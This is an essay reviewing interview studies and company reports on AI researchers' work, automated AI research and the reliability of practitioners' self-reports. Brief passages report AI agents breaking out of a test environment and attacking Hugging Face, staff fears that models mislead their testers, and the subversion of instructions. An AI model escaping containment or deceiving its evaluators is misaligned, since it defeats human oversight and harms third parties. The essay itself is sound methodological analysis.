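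Four participants mentioned a measure of AI progress from the nonprofit METR: the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with about a 50% success rate. One company researcher assumed that this length doubles every four months and thought it needed about five more doublings to reach 40 hours. That puts the milestone about 20 months after the interview, in the spring of 2027, which makes this forecast easier to check than most of the others.

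Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work, which the professor pictured as an enormous search through the settings that affect a model. A doctoral student objected that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change the field, so a model has nothing reliable to learn from. Fifteen participants distinguished in some way between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

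Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers had seen earlier doubts about AI turn out wrong, and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. Academics said that raising the subject could make them look like cranks. Some participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies answerable to investors gain from exaggeration. These explanations could all be true, but with seven people in one group and nine in the other, the interviews can't show which matters most or how large the split is among researchers generally.

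Field and colleagues also report that 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Two participants dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, and a larger group, mostly academics, expressed minimal concern. Those two groups include at least five people, so the 20 must include anyone who was only moderately worried. In 16 transcripts, participants doubted for technical reasons that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 of the 20 had such doubts (20 + 16 − 25).

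The most common concern, raised in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would make every other risk worse. That count is hard to interpret because the interview script included a question about whether participants saw it "significantly amplifying other risks". Mojica-Hanke's interviews about tuning had the same problem. Field (2026) later wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating "one job above all others: their own". The participants, only 11 of whom had ever worked at such a company, mainly feared the consequences for everyone, and losing jobs or relevance came up in just six transcripts.

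### Seventeen people or ten

According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected AI systems with advanced coding or research skills to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments, out of the public's sight. A chart in the paper sorts participants by whether they expected companies to release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The chart leaves out five whose opinion was unclear. The paper does not explain the count of 17, and no obvious way of adding up the chart's figures produces it.

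| Who is included | People | Share of all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly expected companies to keep the models internal | 10 | 40% |
| The same ten, plus the six with mixed answers | 16 | 64% |
| The abstract's figure | 17 | 68% |
| Everyone except the four who expected public release | 21 | 84% |

The interview question could be read in more than one way. It asked, "Will organizations deploy these AI models? Keep internal?", and then what the models would be used for. A company can do both, and some participants expected this. One thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models distilled from it. Answers like this fit the abstract's wording, that the strongest systems will be reserved for internal use. On the chart, though, they could count as internal, mixed or even public, because the company does release something.

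The abstract's word "increasingly" is also weaker than the chart's categories. Three of the six people with mixed answers thought secrecy would vary by company, but they could still have expected more of it on average. If all six agreed with the abstract's wording, adding one person from the unclear group would bring the total to 17.

The two numbers may also come from different readings of the transcripts. Field developed the themes by reading them, while an AI model, Claude, assigned participants to the chart's categories. Field counted reasons as well as predictions. Twelve transcripts contained the argument that releasing a model would help competitors, ten that companies would rather spend scarce computing power on their own research, and six that outsiders might copy or misuse the model. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 12 and 25 people gave at least one reason for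 secrecy, so 17 is quite possible. But a person can give a reason without accepting the conclusion. For example, ten transcripts contained the argument that companies need the income from public release, but only four people expected public release.

The chart is the safer source because its categories are stated. Ten people clearly predicted that companies would keep these models to themselves, which is 40% of the sample, or half of those with a clear view. The figure of 17 may be a fair count of people who expected companies to withhold them to some degree, but nobody outside the team can reproduce it.

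Two other statements in the abstract are stronger than the results. The abstract lists the concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but it appears in six transcripts, while the fear that AI would develop faster than people can understand or control it appears in 17. The abstract also reports that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. In the results, five clearly preferred these to "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. More may have liked both, but the abstract suggests more agreement than the paper documents.

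### Where the time goes

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers at companies, nonprofits and universities for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and studying the results. Six stressed that planning was important, but their descriptions suggest it took little time. Writing code and debugging took far longer, and remained central to their work even after they became managers.

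One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, which makes a language model faster by having it consider only some of the earlier words in a text. Owen showed participants a test task of this kind and asked how much of their work AI would save if it could do such tasks alone. This participant said 60% of their time, while another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both could be right about their own projects, so averaging such answers could be misleading.

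A third participant explained why an AI agent that sometimes fails may be of little use in research. If a researcher asks an agent to try a method from a paper and the code doesn't run, either the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, and the researcher has to redo much of the work to find out which. The same ambiguity exists when people run the experiments.

Owen asked participants to forecast five years ahead. Two expected that agents would by then write code and run experiments from plain descriptions, two expected only modest help, and four were in between. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon manage tasks like the ones in the tests. About two years later, OpenAI announced that it had a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two optimists' forecasts were closest. All eight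 correctly predicted that automation would begin with engineering, but most underestimated how quickly it would progress.

Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 and reported the results in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They asked each participant to imagine a company in which 30 AI copies of every employee worked 30 times as fast, providing 900 times the original mental labour, while computing power grew only at its usual rate. Participants then estimated how long one of their own past projects would have taken at such a company and how fast AI as a whole would advance. The interviewer also asked about particular improvements, such as experiments without bugs.

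| Researcher | Own past project | AI progress overall | Experiments, if nothing had bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | about 3 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, at a cautious estimate | 20 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster |

Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. Their speed-up estimates for past projects therefore imply what share of each project, *s*, was spent waiting for machines. Extra minds cannot shorten that wait, so if the copies divide the rest of the work perfectly, the speed-up is 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / 900). A speed-up of 10 means that about a tenth of the project was waiting, and a speed-up of 1.5 means that about two thirds was. These shares would change if the copies chose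 better experiments and needed less machine time, as they might. Researchers 1 and 4 were perhaps remembering very different projects. The interviewer could have asked directly how long each project had waited for machines, and someone could have checked the answers against the logs.

The participants said they test new code at a small scale first, so that large runs lose little time to bugs. Small trials can mislead, though, because some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. One participant said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. The participants disagreed about bugs partly because the word "bug" can cover a well-written experiment that answers the wrong question.

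Other details are missing because the interviewer promised not to ask for specifics about anyone's current work, and offered to show participants the report before publishing it. One participant was "glad to hear" that others considered computing power a bottleneck, so the interviewer had apparently passed on earlier answers. The team found all five participants through its own contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

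### What OpenAI counted

A company can measure many of the things these researchers estimated. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the median member of the company's research staff was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. The agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour, equivalent to roughly one agent per person running day and night. Running time measures use, and an agent making no progress would presumably add as much to it as a productive one.

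The report supports the claim about the backlog. In August, new security rules restricted where staff could run OpenAI's newest model, Astra, and the number of chips allocated to one kind of training for that class of model fell by 59% in a week. The allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, which suggests that researchers had other work ready.

OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which draws on published literature and brainstorming to divide a frontier company's research into six categories and more than 60 tasks. In January, most of the text that agents produced was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This fits what Field's participants said about ideas being harder to automate. However, Owen's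 participants had described planning as quick, so it might account for little text even if agents did all of it.

OpenAI researchers who used to message a knowledgeable colleague now seem to be asking an AI agent instead, which changes how they get the kind of know-how that interviewers usually look for. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments were failing, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined. OpenAI's staff say that agents are now very good at troubleshooting the company's own systems. Asking an agent probably leaves a written record, but only the company can read it.

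In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that required watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that required writing the code that runs models for users.

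These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over as well as on the agents' ability, as OpenAI acknowledges. In an invented example, agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones. If a quarter of the tasks are routine, the overall rate is about 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make 72% of the tasks routine, the rate rises to 46% even though the agents have not improved. Researchers who trust their agents may also give them harder work, and then the rate understates the improvement. A rise this large, found in both ranges, most likely reflects both better agents and changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

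For the September report, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether each session succeeded, and excluded sessions where the classifier was uncertain. Failures may be harder to recognise than successes, since a subtle mistake can look like finished work. If so, excluding the uncertain sessions would make the agents' success rate look higher than it was.

Press accounts left out some of these details. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, includes the summary line that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But the 25% is the success rate without human intervention, so the other 75% includes tasks that agents finished with a person's help. In the September report, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

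EconoTimes also says that researchers surveyed for the November report would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep their agents. Holstein's survey had no such question. The choice was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents. Their answer is still hard to reconcile with the view that computing power is what limits research, unless agents help a team get much more out of the computing power it has left.

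No outside interviewer could have collected these numbers. But OpenAI decides which ones to publish, and says that it weighs openness against security and the protection of proprietary information. When a member of the team introduced *Research acceleration* on the forum LessWrong, they asked readers which graphs were "net positive vs net negative" for the company to have published. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI has two reasons to show that progress is fast, because it is warning about that progress and also sells the agents responsible for it, though it published the unflattering 25% figure too.

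Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to using agents that edit whole files. This sequence resembles the first steps Field's participants described.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that tests of AI ability may not show how much research companies have automated. They propose at least 14 measures, including staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and counts of how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They suggest that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals. OpenAI's November report includes a survey and an estimate of where researchers directed their effort, but the company collected and interpreted both itself.

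### What staff tell journalists

A company's reports are unlikely to include its employees' complaints about it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an account of disputes inside the two companies, which the news site Axios published on 24 November 2026. Axios based its account on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous people familiar with the disputes. Some employees feared that their companies' internal models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected that their leaders cared more about winning the race. Some thought people would always be able to control the models, while others wanted all new training to stop. Several worried that models could mislead the people testing them.

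Field's participants were anonymous too, and one company researcher reported being "impressed so far" with how openly leaders discussed such worries. Between those interviews and the Axios ones, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff who talk to a reporter about internal disputes also often have a grievance, while researchers who accept an invitation to an academic study need not. The remarks don't contradict each other, because leaders can discuss a danger openly and still go on training.

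Journalists' interviews can reveal conflicts that an academic study with reviewed quotations may miss, but journalists don't publish their list of questions or how many people declined, and readers can't tell how common a view is. A source described as "familiar with the debates" may not even work at the company. Some staff have spoken under their own names, which helps readers judge what they say. Wright quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in September that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". Selsam could publish that because it is a general argument, but a named employee would find it much harder to describe the particular test that prompted it.

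Axios also reported that by late 2026 both companies had stronger models in-house than on sale. Ten of Field's participants had clearly predicted in 2025 that companies would keep models that speed up research in-house. The main reasons participants gave were competitors and scarce computing power, and those who mentioned security were thinking of outsiders copying or misusing a model. The staff who spoke to Axios worried instead that the companies might not be able to control the models.

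## Who is interviewed and what they are free to say

The people who spoke to Axios had decided to talk, and readers know nothing about the colleagues who refused. Academic interviewers also hear only from practitioners they can find and who agree to take part, many of whom have promised to keep their employers' secrets. Practitioners are easiest to find at large technology companies and universities. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, cite 13 earlier studies that recruited from these two groups and only three that did not. Mojica-Hanke's team later wrote that researchers had neglected academics, and recruited academics from its own contacts.

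### Who the researchers reached

The table compares recruitment in eight of the main interview studies. "Not given" means a study's description of its recruitment omits the information.

| Study | People approached | People interviewed | Their employers | Their location | Did the interviewers work for the same firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amershi and colleagues | Not given | 14 | Microsoft | Not given | Yes, eight of the nine researchers |
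| Holstein and colleagues | Contacts at over 30 companies | 35 | Ten large companies, unnamed | Several countries | Unclear; four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | Not given | 53 | Startups, large companies and universities | India 23, United States 16, Nigeria 10, Kenya 2, Ghana 1, Uganda 1 | Unclear; all the researchers worked at Google |
| Hopkins and Booth | Not given | 17 | Mostly startups | Not given | No |
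| Hohman and colleagues | Not given | 30 | Apple | Not given | Yes, all of them |
| Shankar and colleagues | Three to five in each of six rounds | 18 | Companies of all sizes | United States 16, elsewhere 2 | No |
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | 38 | 14 | Universities and industrial laboratories | Not given | Unclear; all were the researchers' contacts |
| Field and colleagues | 182 | 25 | Frontier AI companies 7, universities 9, others 9 | Not given | No |

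Only two of the eight studies give an exact number of people approached. Field's team interviewed about 14% of the people it invited, and Mojica-Hanke's team interviewed 37%. Personal connections probably helped Mojica-Hanke's team, because fewer than 8% replied to the survey it e-mailed to authors picked from published articles. The 157 people who did not take part in Field's study may have been busy, bound to secrecy or uninterested in the subject, and each reason would skew the sample differently.

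The Berkeley team invited at most about 30 people and interviewed 18. It chose whom to invite from a list of its own contacts and people who had answered notices in online communities, so the high response rate does not reflect most of the selection, which happened before the invitations went out.

### How one participant leads to the next

Most of these studies used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other participants, and people tend to know others who think as they do. Suppose that half the researchers in a field expect AI to automate their work soon, and that researchers asked to suggest a participant name someone who shares their view four times out of five. A team starts with four believers, each of whom names four more people. About 13 of those 16 will be believers, so the team ends up with about 17 believers among 20 participants, even though the field is evenly split.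 If recruits kept naming others, the share of believers among new recruits would fall from 80% to 68% in the next round and 61% in the one after. A study of 20 people has little room for long chains, so its sample depends heavily on whom the team recruits first.

The four-in-five figure is invented, but it illustrates a real tendency. Field's participants generally reported that their colleagues and organisations saw the risks of automated research much as they did. The team asked participants to name people who disagree, but this helps only if they know any.

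Snowball sampling also favours well-connected people. Microsoft's researchers started with team leaders and interviewed mostly managers. Apple's researchers stopped recruiting when participants suggested nobody new, which is good evidence that they had covered the experts who know one another. But they would probably have missed an engineer who shrinks models for one product and never consults those experts.

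The Berkeley study's sample stayed concentrated in the western United States despite efforts to correct the imbalance. Five of the six people in the first round worked there, as did seven of the 12 recruited after those efforts began, including both people in the last round. Shankar and colleagues nevertheless describe their sample as "a comprehensive cross-section" of machine learning engineers. It is reasonably varied by industry and company size, but not by country.

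### Practitioners outside the largest companies

Hopkins and Booth recruited through cold e-mails, their own contacts and their participants' contacts. Of the 17 people they interviewed, 12 worked at startups, two at publicly listed companies, and one each at a small company, a city government and a venture capital firm. Several companies turned them down, saying "we don't do ML", although some of them advertised machine learning on their websites. The Berkeley team interviewed only people who described themselves as machine learning engineers, so it would have missed practitioners at such companies.

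Tight budgets changed how these practitioners worked. Large companies often train the same model several times on the same data, because the versions can have different faults, and keep the best one. Only one participant's employer could afford to do this. A startup that analysed videos of dogs retrained its single model whenever it had collected more data, and could not predict which abilities would get worse. It considered building a separate model for each breed, but these would have been harder to test and probably worse for mixed breeds. In the meantime, it added new kinds of data as rarely as it could. Hopkins and Booth point out that such caution can prolong biases in a deployed model.

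The startup could store every version of its data and models only because Google had given it free cloud storage credit. Two language-learning startups found that users expected translations as good as Google Translate's. They could not afford to match that quality or pay for Google's service, so they limited what their products did. After lengthy development, a property company concluded that automating much of its work was not worth the cost.

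The participants also relied on institutional knowledge, which Hopkins and Booth define as information spread across a team that nobody records. One called it "water cooler talk". Another kept track of large changes to data and models through informal conversations, and a third had learned from users' complaints which errors mattered. Only one participant, the assistant director of a city's data analytics office, described deliberately recording such knowledge, in notes attached to each dataset. Hopkins and Booth suspect that working for a public body explains this.

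With one person in the public sector, that is only a guess. The count also depends on what qualifies as documentation. Four companies kept extensive records of model versions, and another participant was trying out standard forms for describing models. Version records show what changed but not why, so Hopkins and Booth had good reason to treat them separately. They made no audio recordings, to put participants at ease, and wrote transcripts from their notes, so a passing remark that a colleague kept a notebook could have been lost.

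It is harder to show that company size caused the differences from earlier studies, because Hopkins and Booth compared their interviews with other people's published findings. Their participants also held more senior posts than most of the others in the table: five were chief technology officers, and only two had the title data engineer or data scientist. The best evidence comes from within the sample, where only the participant whose employer most resembled a large technology company trained models repeatedly. That employer also spent more than six months of engineering time complying with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, while most other participants said the law had barely affected them. One participant is weak evidence, but budgets could plausibly explain both differences.

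Many of the findings were the same at small organisations. Participants there also tried to reduce bias by collecting more varied data, as Holstein's had at large companies, and struggled to explain the limits of machine learning to managers. Findings that hold in such a different sample are more likely to be general.

### Researchers who interview their colleagues

An outsider could not have e-mailed 4,195 people on Microsoft's internal mailing lists, and could not easily have identified the 30 people at Apple to ask about shrinking models. Hohman's team says that Apple has "a rare concentration" of such experts. An interviewer from the same company also understands its tools, and participants can discuss an unreleased product with them without breaching confidentiality, even if the details are never published. Hohman's team later briefed the participants and their teams on the results,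 which gave colleagues a chance to spot mistakes.

This closeness also has drawbacks. Hohman's team lists the power relations between interviewer and participant among the study's limitations. An engineer who calls an internal tool useless may be criticising something the interviewer's friends built, and still has to work with them. Replacing names with codes gives participants little protection from colleagues. The Apple paper lists each participant's code, job type and years of experience in machine learning and in compression. Many of the experts had recommended one another, so some could probably work out who had said what.

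Companies can also require approval before their researchers publish, and readers rarely learn what was cut or changed to get it. One visible example is the Microsoft chart, where the researchers left off the scale and removed the names of the nine product areas it compares. Readers can see that some areas rated themselves higher than others, but not which ones or by how much. Another company would need those details to copy the higher-rated areas.

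Participants from a single company may also mistake its habits for features of machine learning in general. Hohman's team warns that its participants may hold beliefs specific to Apple. Amershi's team expected many of its lessons to apply elsewhere because Microsoft's projects are so varied, but varied projects can still share internal software, training courses and hiring practices.

Researchers who work for one company face a different problem when they interview people at others. Sambasivan's team told participants that it worked for Google. Seventeen of them were startup founders, who may have seen Google as a possible customer, investor or competitor. That could have made them either more candid about failures or less.

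### What participants must withhold

Employees who sign a confidentiality agreement promise not to reveal their employer's secrets, often even after they leave. In machine learning, these secrets may include the source of the training data, the size of an unreleased model, the computing budget and the names of customers. An engineer can usually tell an interviewer that retraining fixed a fault, but perhaps not which data the team used or how much money the fault cost. Interviews therefore contain many general rules and complaints but few figures, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether an answer is vague or deliberately guarded.

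Companies' caution most strongly affects who takes part. Holstein's team wrote to contacts at more than 30 companies and ended up with participants from ten. Contacts often declined because they feared that their company's name would leak to the press, at a time when journalists were exposing biased products. Some distrusted researchers, who they felt had gained from criticising companies' products in public instead of helping to improve them. Others worried about accidentally revealing trade secrets. The companies with the worst problems had the most to lose by taking part, so the study may understate how serious the problems were.

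The team promised not to link findings to any person, team or company, to destroy the recordings after transcribing them, and to let participants review their quotations. Field's team went further, promising to delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete. Such promises persuade people to speak, but they also prevent anyone from returning to the interviews to check a surprising count.

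Anonymity also removes information that readers need to interpret a remark. Sambasivan's team gives the location of the African participants it quotes only as "East Africa" or "West Africa", because so few people in the region do this kind of work. The participant who warned that a mistaken model could leave a patient to go blind worked in an unnamed West African country, so readers cannot look up how clinics there maintain their cameras or which law covers patients' records. The labels also protect East African participants less, since each of their quotations comes from one of only three people in Kenya or Uganda, while eleven participants were in Nigeria or Ghana.

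Field's study describes all 11 current and former researchers at frontier companies only as research scientists. Some participants expected secrecy to vary between companies, and the study contrasts Meta's open culture with OpenAI's more closed one. It matters a great deal whether someone who predicts that a company will keep its models secret works there or is guessing about a rival, but readers can't tell from the label. The redaction is incomplete, though, because the appendix names the university of one student whom the main list identifies only as a student.

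Shankar's team published more about its interviewees, listing each engineer's industry, company size, range of years of experience and broad location. A reader can see that a remark about retraining comes from a small finance company and judge it accordingly. But few large companies in the western United States build self-driving cars, so it is not hard to narrow down which one employs the manager who praised fast experiments.

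### Where participants live

Psychologists call samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations "WEIRD". According to *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), 96% of research samples in psychology came from such populations, which make up 12% of the world's people. In 2021, Linxen and colleagues examined 2,768 papers published between 2016 and 2020 at CHI, the most prestigious conference in human-computer interaction. They found that 73.13% of the participant samples came from Western countries, though the non-Western share had been rising, according to *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023).

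These figures cover all kinds of studies, not just interviews with practitioners, but the likely cause, that researchers study people in the country where they work, applies to both. *WEIRD FAccTs* reports that this was the case in 81.2% of CHI papers. The studies in the table above fit this pattern. Sambasivan's team included interviewers in India, West Africa and the United States, and 70% of its participants worked in or on projects in India and Africa. The Berkeley team found 16 of its 18 participants in the United States. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn prototypes into working products, draws on 13 practitioners, all in Europe. Both that study and Sambasivan's held their interviews in English, which leaves out anyone not comfortable speaking it.

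Many papers do not give participants' locations. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies of how people interact with robots and found that about 31% gave the location of the study and about 9% gave the participants' nationality. Five of the eight studies in the table do not list countries when they describe their recruitment.

The studies report even less about gender. Sambasivan's team interviewed 45 men and eight women, and attributes the imbalance both to the industry and to the limits of its own sampling. The sample is representative if about 85% of such practitioners are men, but not if the researchers' contacts happened to be men. The Microsoft, Berkeley and Field studies, and Hopkins and Booth's, list participants' jobs and employers but not their gender, so even this comparison is impossible.

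Where practitioners work matters more for some subjects than for others. Rounding a model's numbers has the same effect everywhere, but pay, data protection law and the attitudes of colleagues vary from place to place. Field's interviews suggest that opinions about AI do too. A professor from China said that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies mostly wanted to use AI to make money. Several people with European connections reported similar scepticism. Field and colleagues rightly call these comparisons speculative, because a handful of participants were describing whole countries.

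### Depth instead of representation

When critics complain about their samples, researchers who interview practitioners reply that they want to understand how a few people work and why, and that surveys can measure how common a practice is. Hohman's team says it chose long conversations because a survey is less suited to exploration, and it cautions readers against treating its participants' advice as universal. Field's team also says it wanted to learn the reasons behind people's expectations.

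Many findings don't depend on a representative sample. One participant is enough to show that a practice exists, and if the account explains a mechanism, readers can judge where else it would apply. The story of the jittering boxes at Apple, for example, would be no more convincing if the 30 participants had been a random sample of the world's engineers.

The reply does not cover claims about how common something is, which researchers often make while disclaiming them. Sambasivan's team calls data cascades "pervasive" based on the 92% figure for its own participants. The Berkeley team says it aimed for a representative sample. When a paper makes such a claim, readers can fairly ask who was left out of the sample.

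Even a study that aims only at depth needs varied participants, because people in the same circumstances tend to give the same explanation. Hopkins and Booth looked for people with less money and learned that a gift of cloud storage decided whether one team could keep its old models. Nobody in a sample drawn entirely from large companies would have told them this. The finding is useful whether or not their 17 participants were representative.

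An interviewer may learn the company, the country, the product and what the failure cost, and then have to remove all four before publication. The argument that detail makes up for an unrepresentative sample is therefore weakest for the most secretive companies, where readers get neither a representative sample nor the full detail. Researchers can do little about the contracts, but they could always report how many people refused to be interviewed and what reasons they gave, which would reveal nothing about the people who agreed.

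## How far interview answers support conclusions about practice

Even if every practitioner accepted an interview and could speak freely, their answers might not match what they do at work. Sociologists have argued about this gap since the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple to see whether businesses would refuse to serve them. The couple was refused once in 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Six months later LaPiere asked the same proprietors whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

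Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. One of their examples is Pager and Quillian's study of hiring. Employers' survey answers implied that 61.7% would call back a black man with a criminal record, but 14.7% did so when such men applied.

An engineer describing last month's work has an easier task than an employer imagining a stranger, but people misreport their past too. Factory workers questioned in the 1950s exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. Dean, who studied them, thought they were unconsciously reporting how often they pictured themselves going or how often they ought to go. An engineer asked how the team checks its data may likewise describe what a careful team would do.

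Jerolmack and Khan ask researchers who use interviews either to present the answers as what people say or to show that answers of that kind predict behaviour, as they do for voting. They also accept that researchers can use interviews to reconstruct the order of past events and to learn about practices they cannot observe. Many of the best findings about practitioners are of this sort. The Apple specialists' story of the jittering boxes, for example, recounts a sequence of events.

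*Talk Is Cheap* drew several replies the same year. According to Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, Lamont and Swidler replied that talk is itself a kind of action and that people's stories are crucial for understanding how they see themselves and their world. Cerulo (2014), in *Reassessing the Problem*, offered three suggestions for moderating the critique. Lamont and Swidler's point about talk applies well to some of the practitioner studies. When data scientists explain a model to a bank's lawyers to win their trust, talking is the work they are doing. The point doesn't help support a claim such as "most teams test for bias", because the reader wants to know whether the teams actually test.

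### Developers who felt faster

The clearest measurement of this gap among software developers comes from a trial by the nonprofit METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed the tasks themselves, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

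| Whose figure | Change in time when AI is allowed | A job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Result of the trial | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even the low end contradicts the developers.

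The figure that contradicted the developers came from their own records of how long they had spent on each job. The researchers compared the jobs done with AI to those done without it, and used screen recordings to check that people kept to the rules. The developers apparently misjudged how long a job would have taken otherwise, rather than how long it took. Nobody can remember the former because nobody does the same job twice. Similarly, Wan's team interviewed people about how machine learning differs from other software work, and its survey confirmed only about a third of the differences they described. An interviewee's account of one event therefore deserves more trust than the same person's view of what caused it or how it compares with something else.

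The trial provides little evidence about today's tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, for reasons it learned by asking the participants. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a job had taken. Other developers refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial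 probably missed the jobs and people that AI helped most, so the real speed-up was probably larger. Measurement had corrected developers' opinions in the first trial, but logs of working time could not have revealed the jobs that nobody submitted in the second. METR learned about those from the developers' answers.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both can be true, because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an afternoon that would once have taken weeks but was never worth that much time. But answers to two of the questions about value should have matched and did not. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, either because they had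 learned from the first trial to be realistic or because they had learned which answer to expect. About 2% of the people METR e-mailed took part.

A newer design removes the participants' choice of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everybody had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everybody had AI, people who refuse to work without it could take part, but the pilot can't show how much either model speeds up work compared with using no AI.

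### Watching the work, or reading its traces

Most interviewers have no records like METR's time data to check answers against. Hohman's team could not watch all of its Apple colleagues' work and says this made its findings less specific. Sambasivan and colleagues at Google could not watch anyone work, but they consider their participants' reports valid because they approached each theme through several questions and asked for examples. Asking for examples was the right precaution, given the errors the METR developers made. But an example can show that something happened without showing how common it is, so examples give less support to the study's best-known result, which is a percentage.

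Unlike the Google team, Samir Passi and Steven Jackson could draw on direct observation. *Trust in Data Science* (2018) is based on six months of fieldwork with a data science team inside a company. It describes recurring tensions over what the numbers meant, results that clashed with people's intuition, data that not everyone believed, and models that nobody could fully inspect. The team and its colleagues settled these partly by calculation and partly by negotiation. Hong's interviews gave mostly the data scientists' side of such negotiations, but a fieldworker can hear both sides in the same meeting, including the arguments that failed. The drawback is that the fieldwork covers a single company, which may be unusual, and whose staff know they are being watched.

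Records of work cover far more companies than interviews do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events from 718 firms, including code changes, task tracker entries and calendar appointments. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, the cause was a bottleneck in code review: reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The agent builders whom Lyu's team interviewed had also said that their effort was shifting towards code review. The two studies cover different people and have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence of this shift. The logs would not show how reviewers felt about the change or what they had started to skip.

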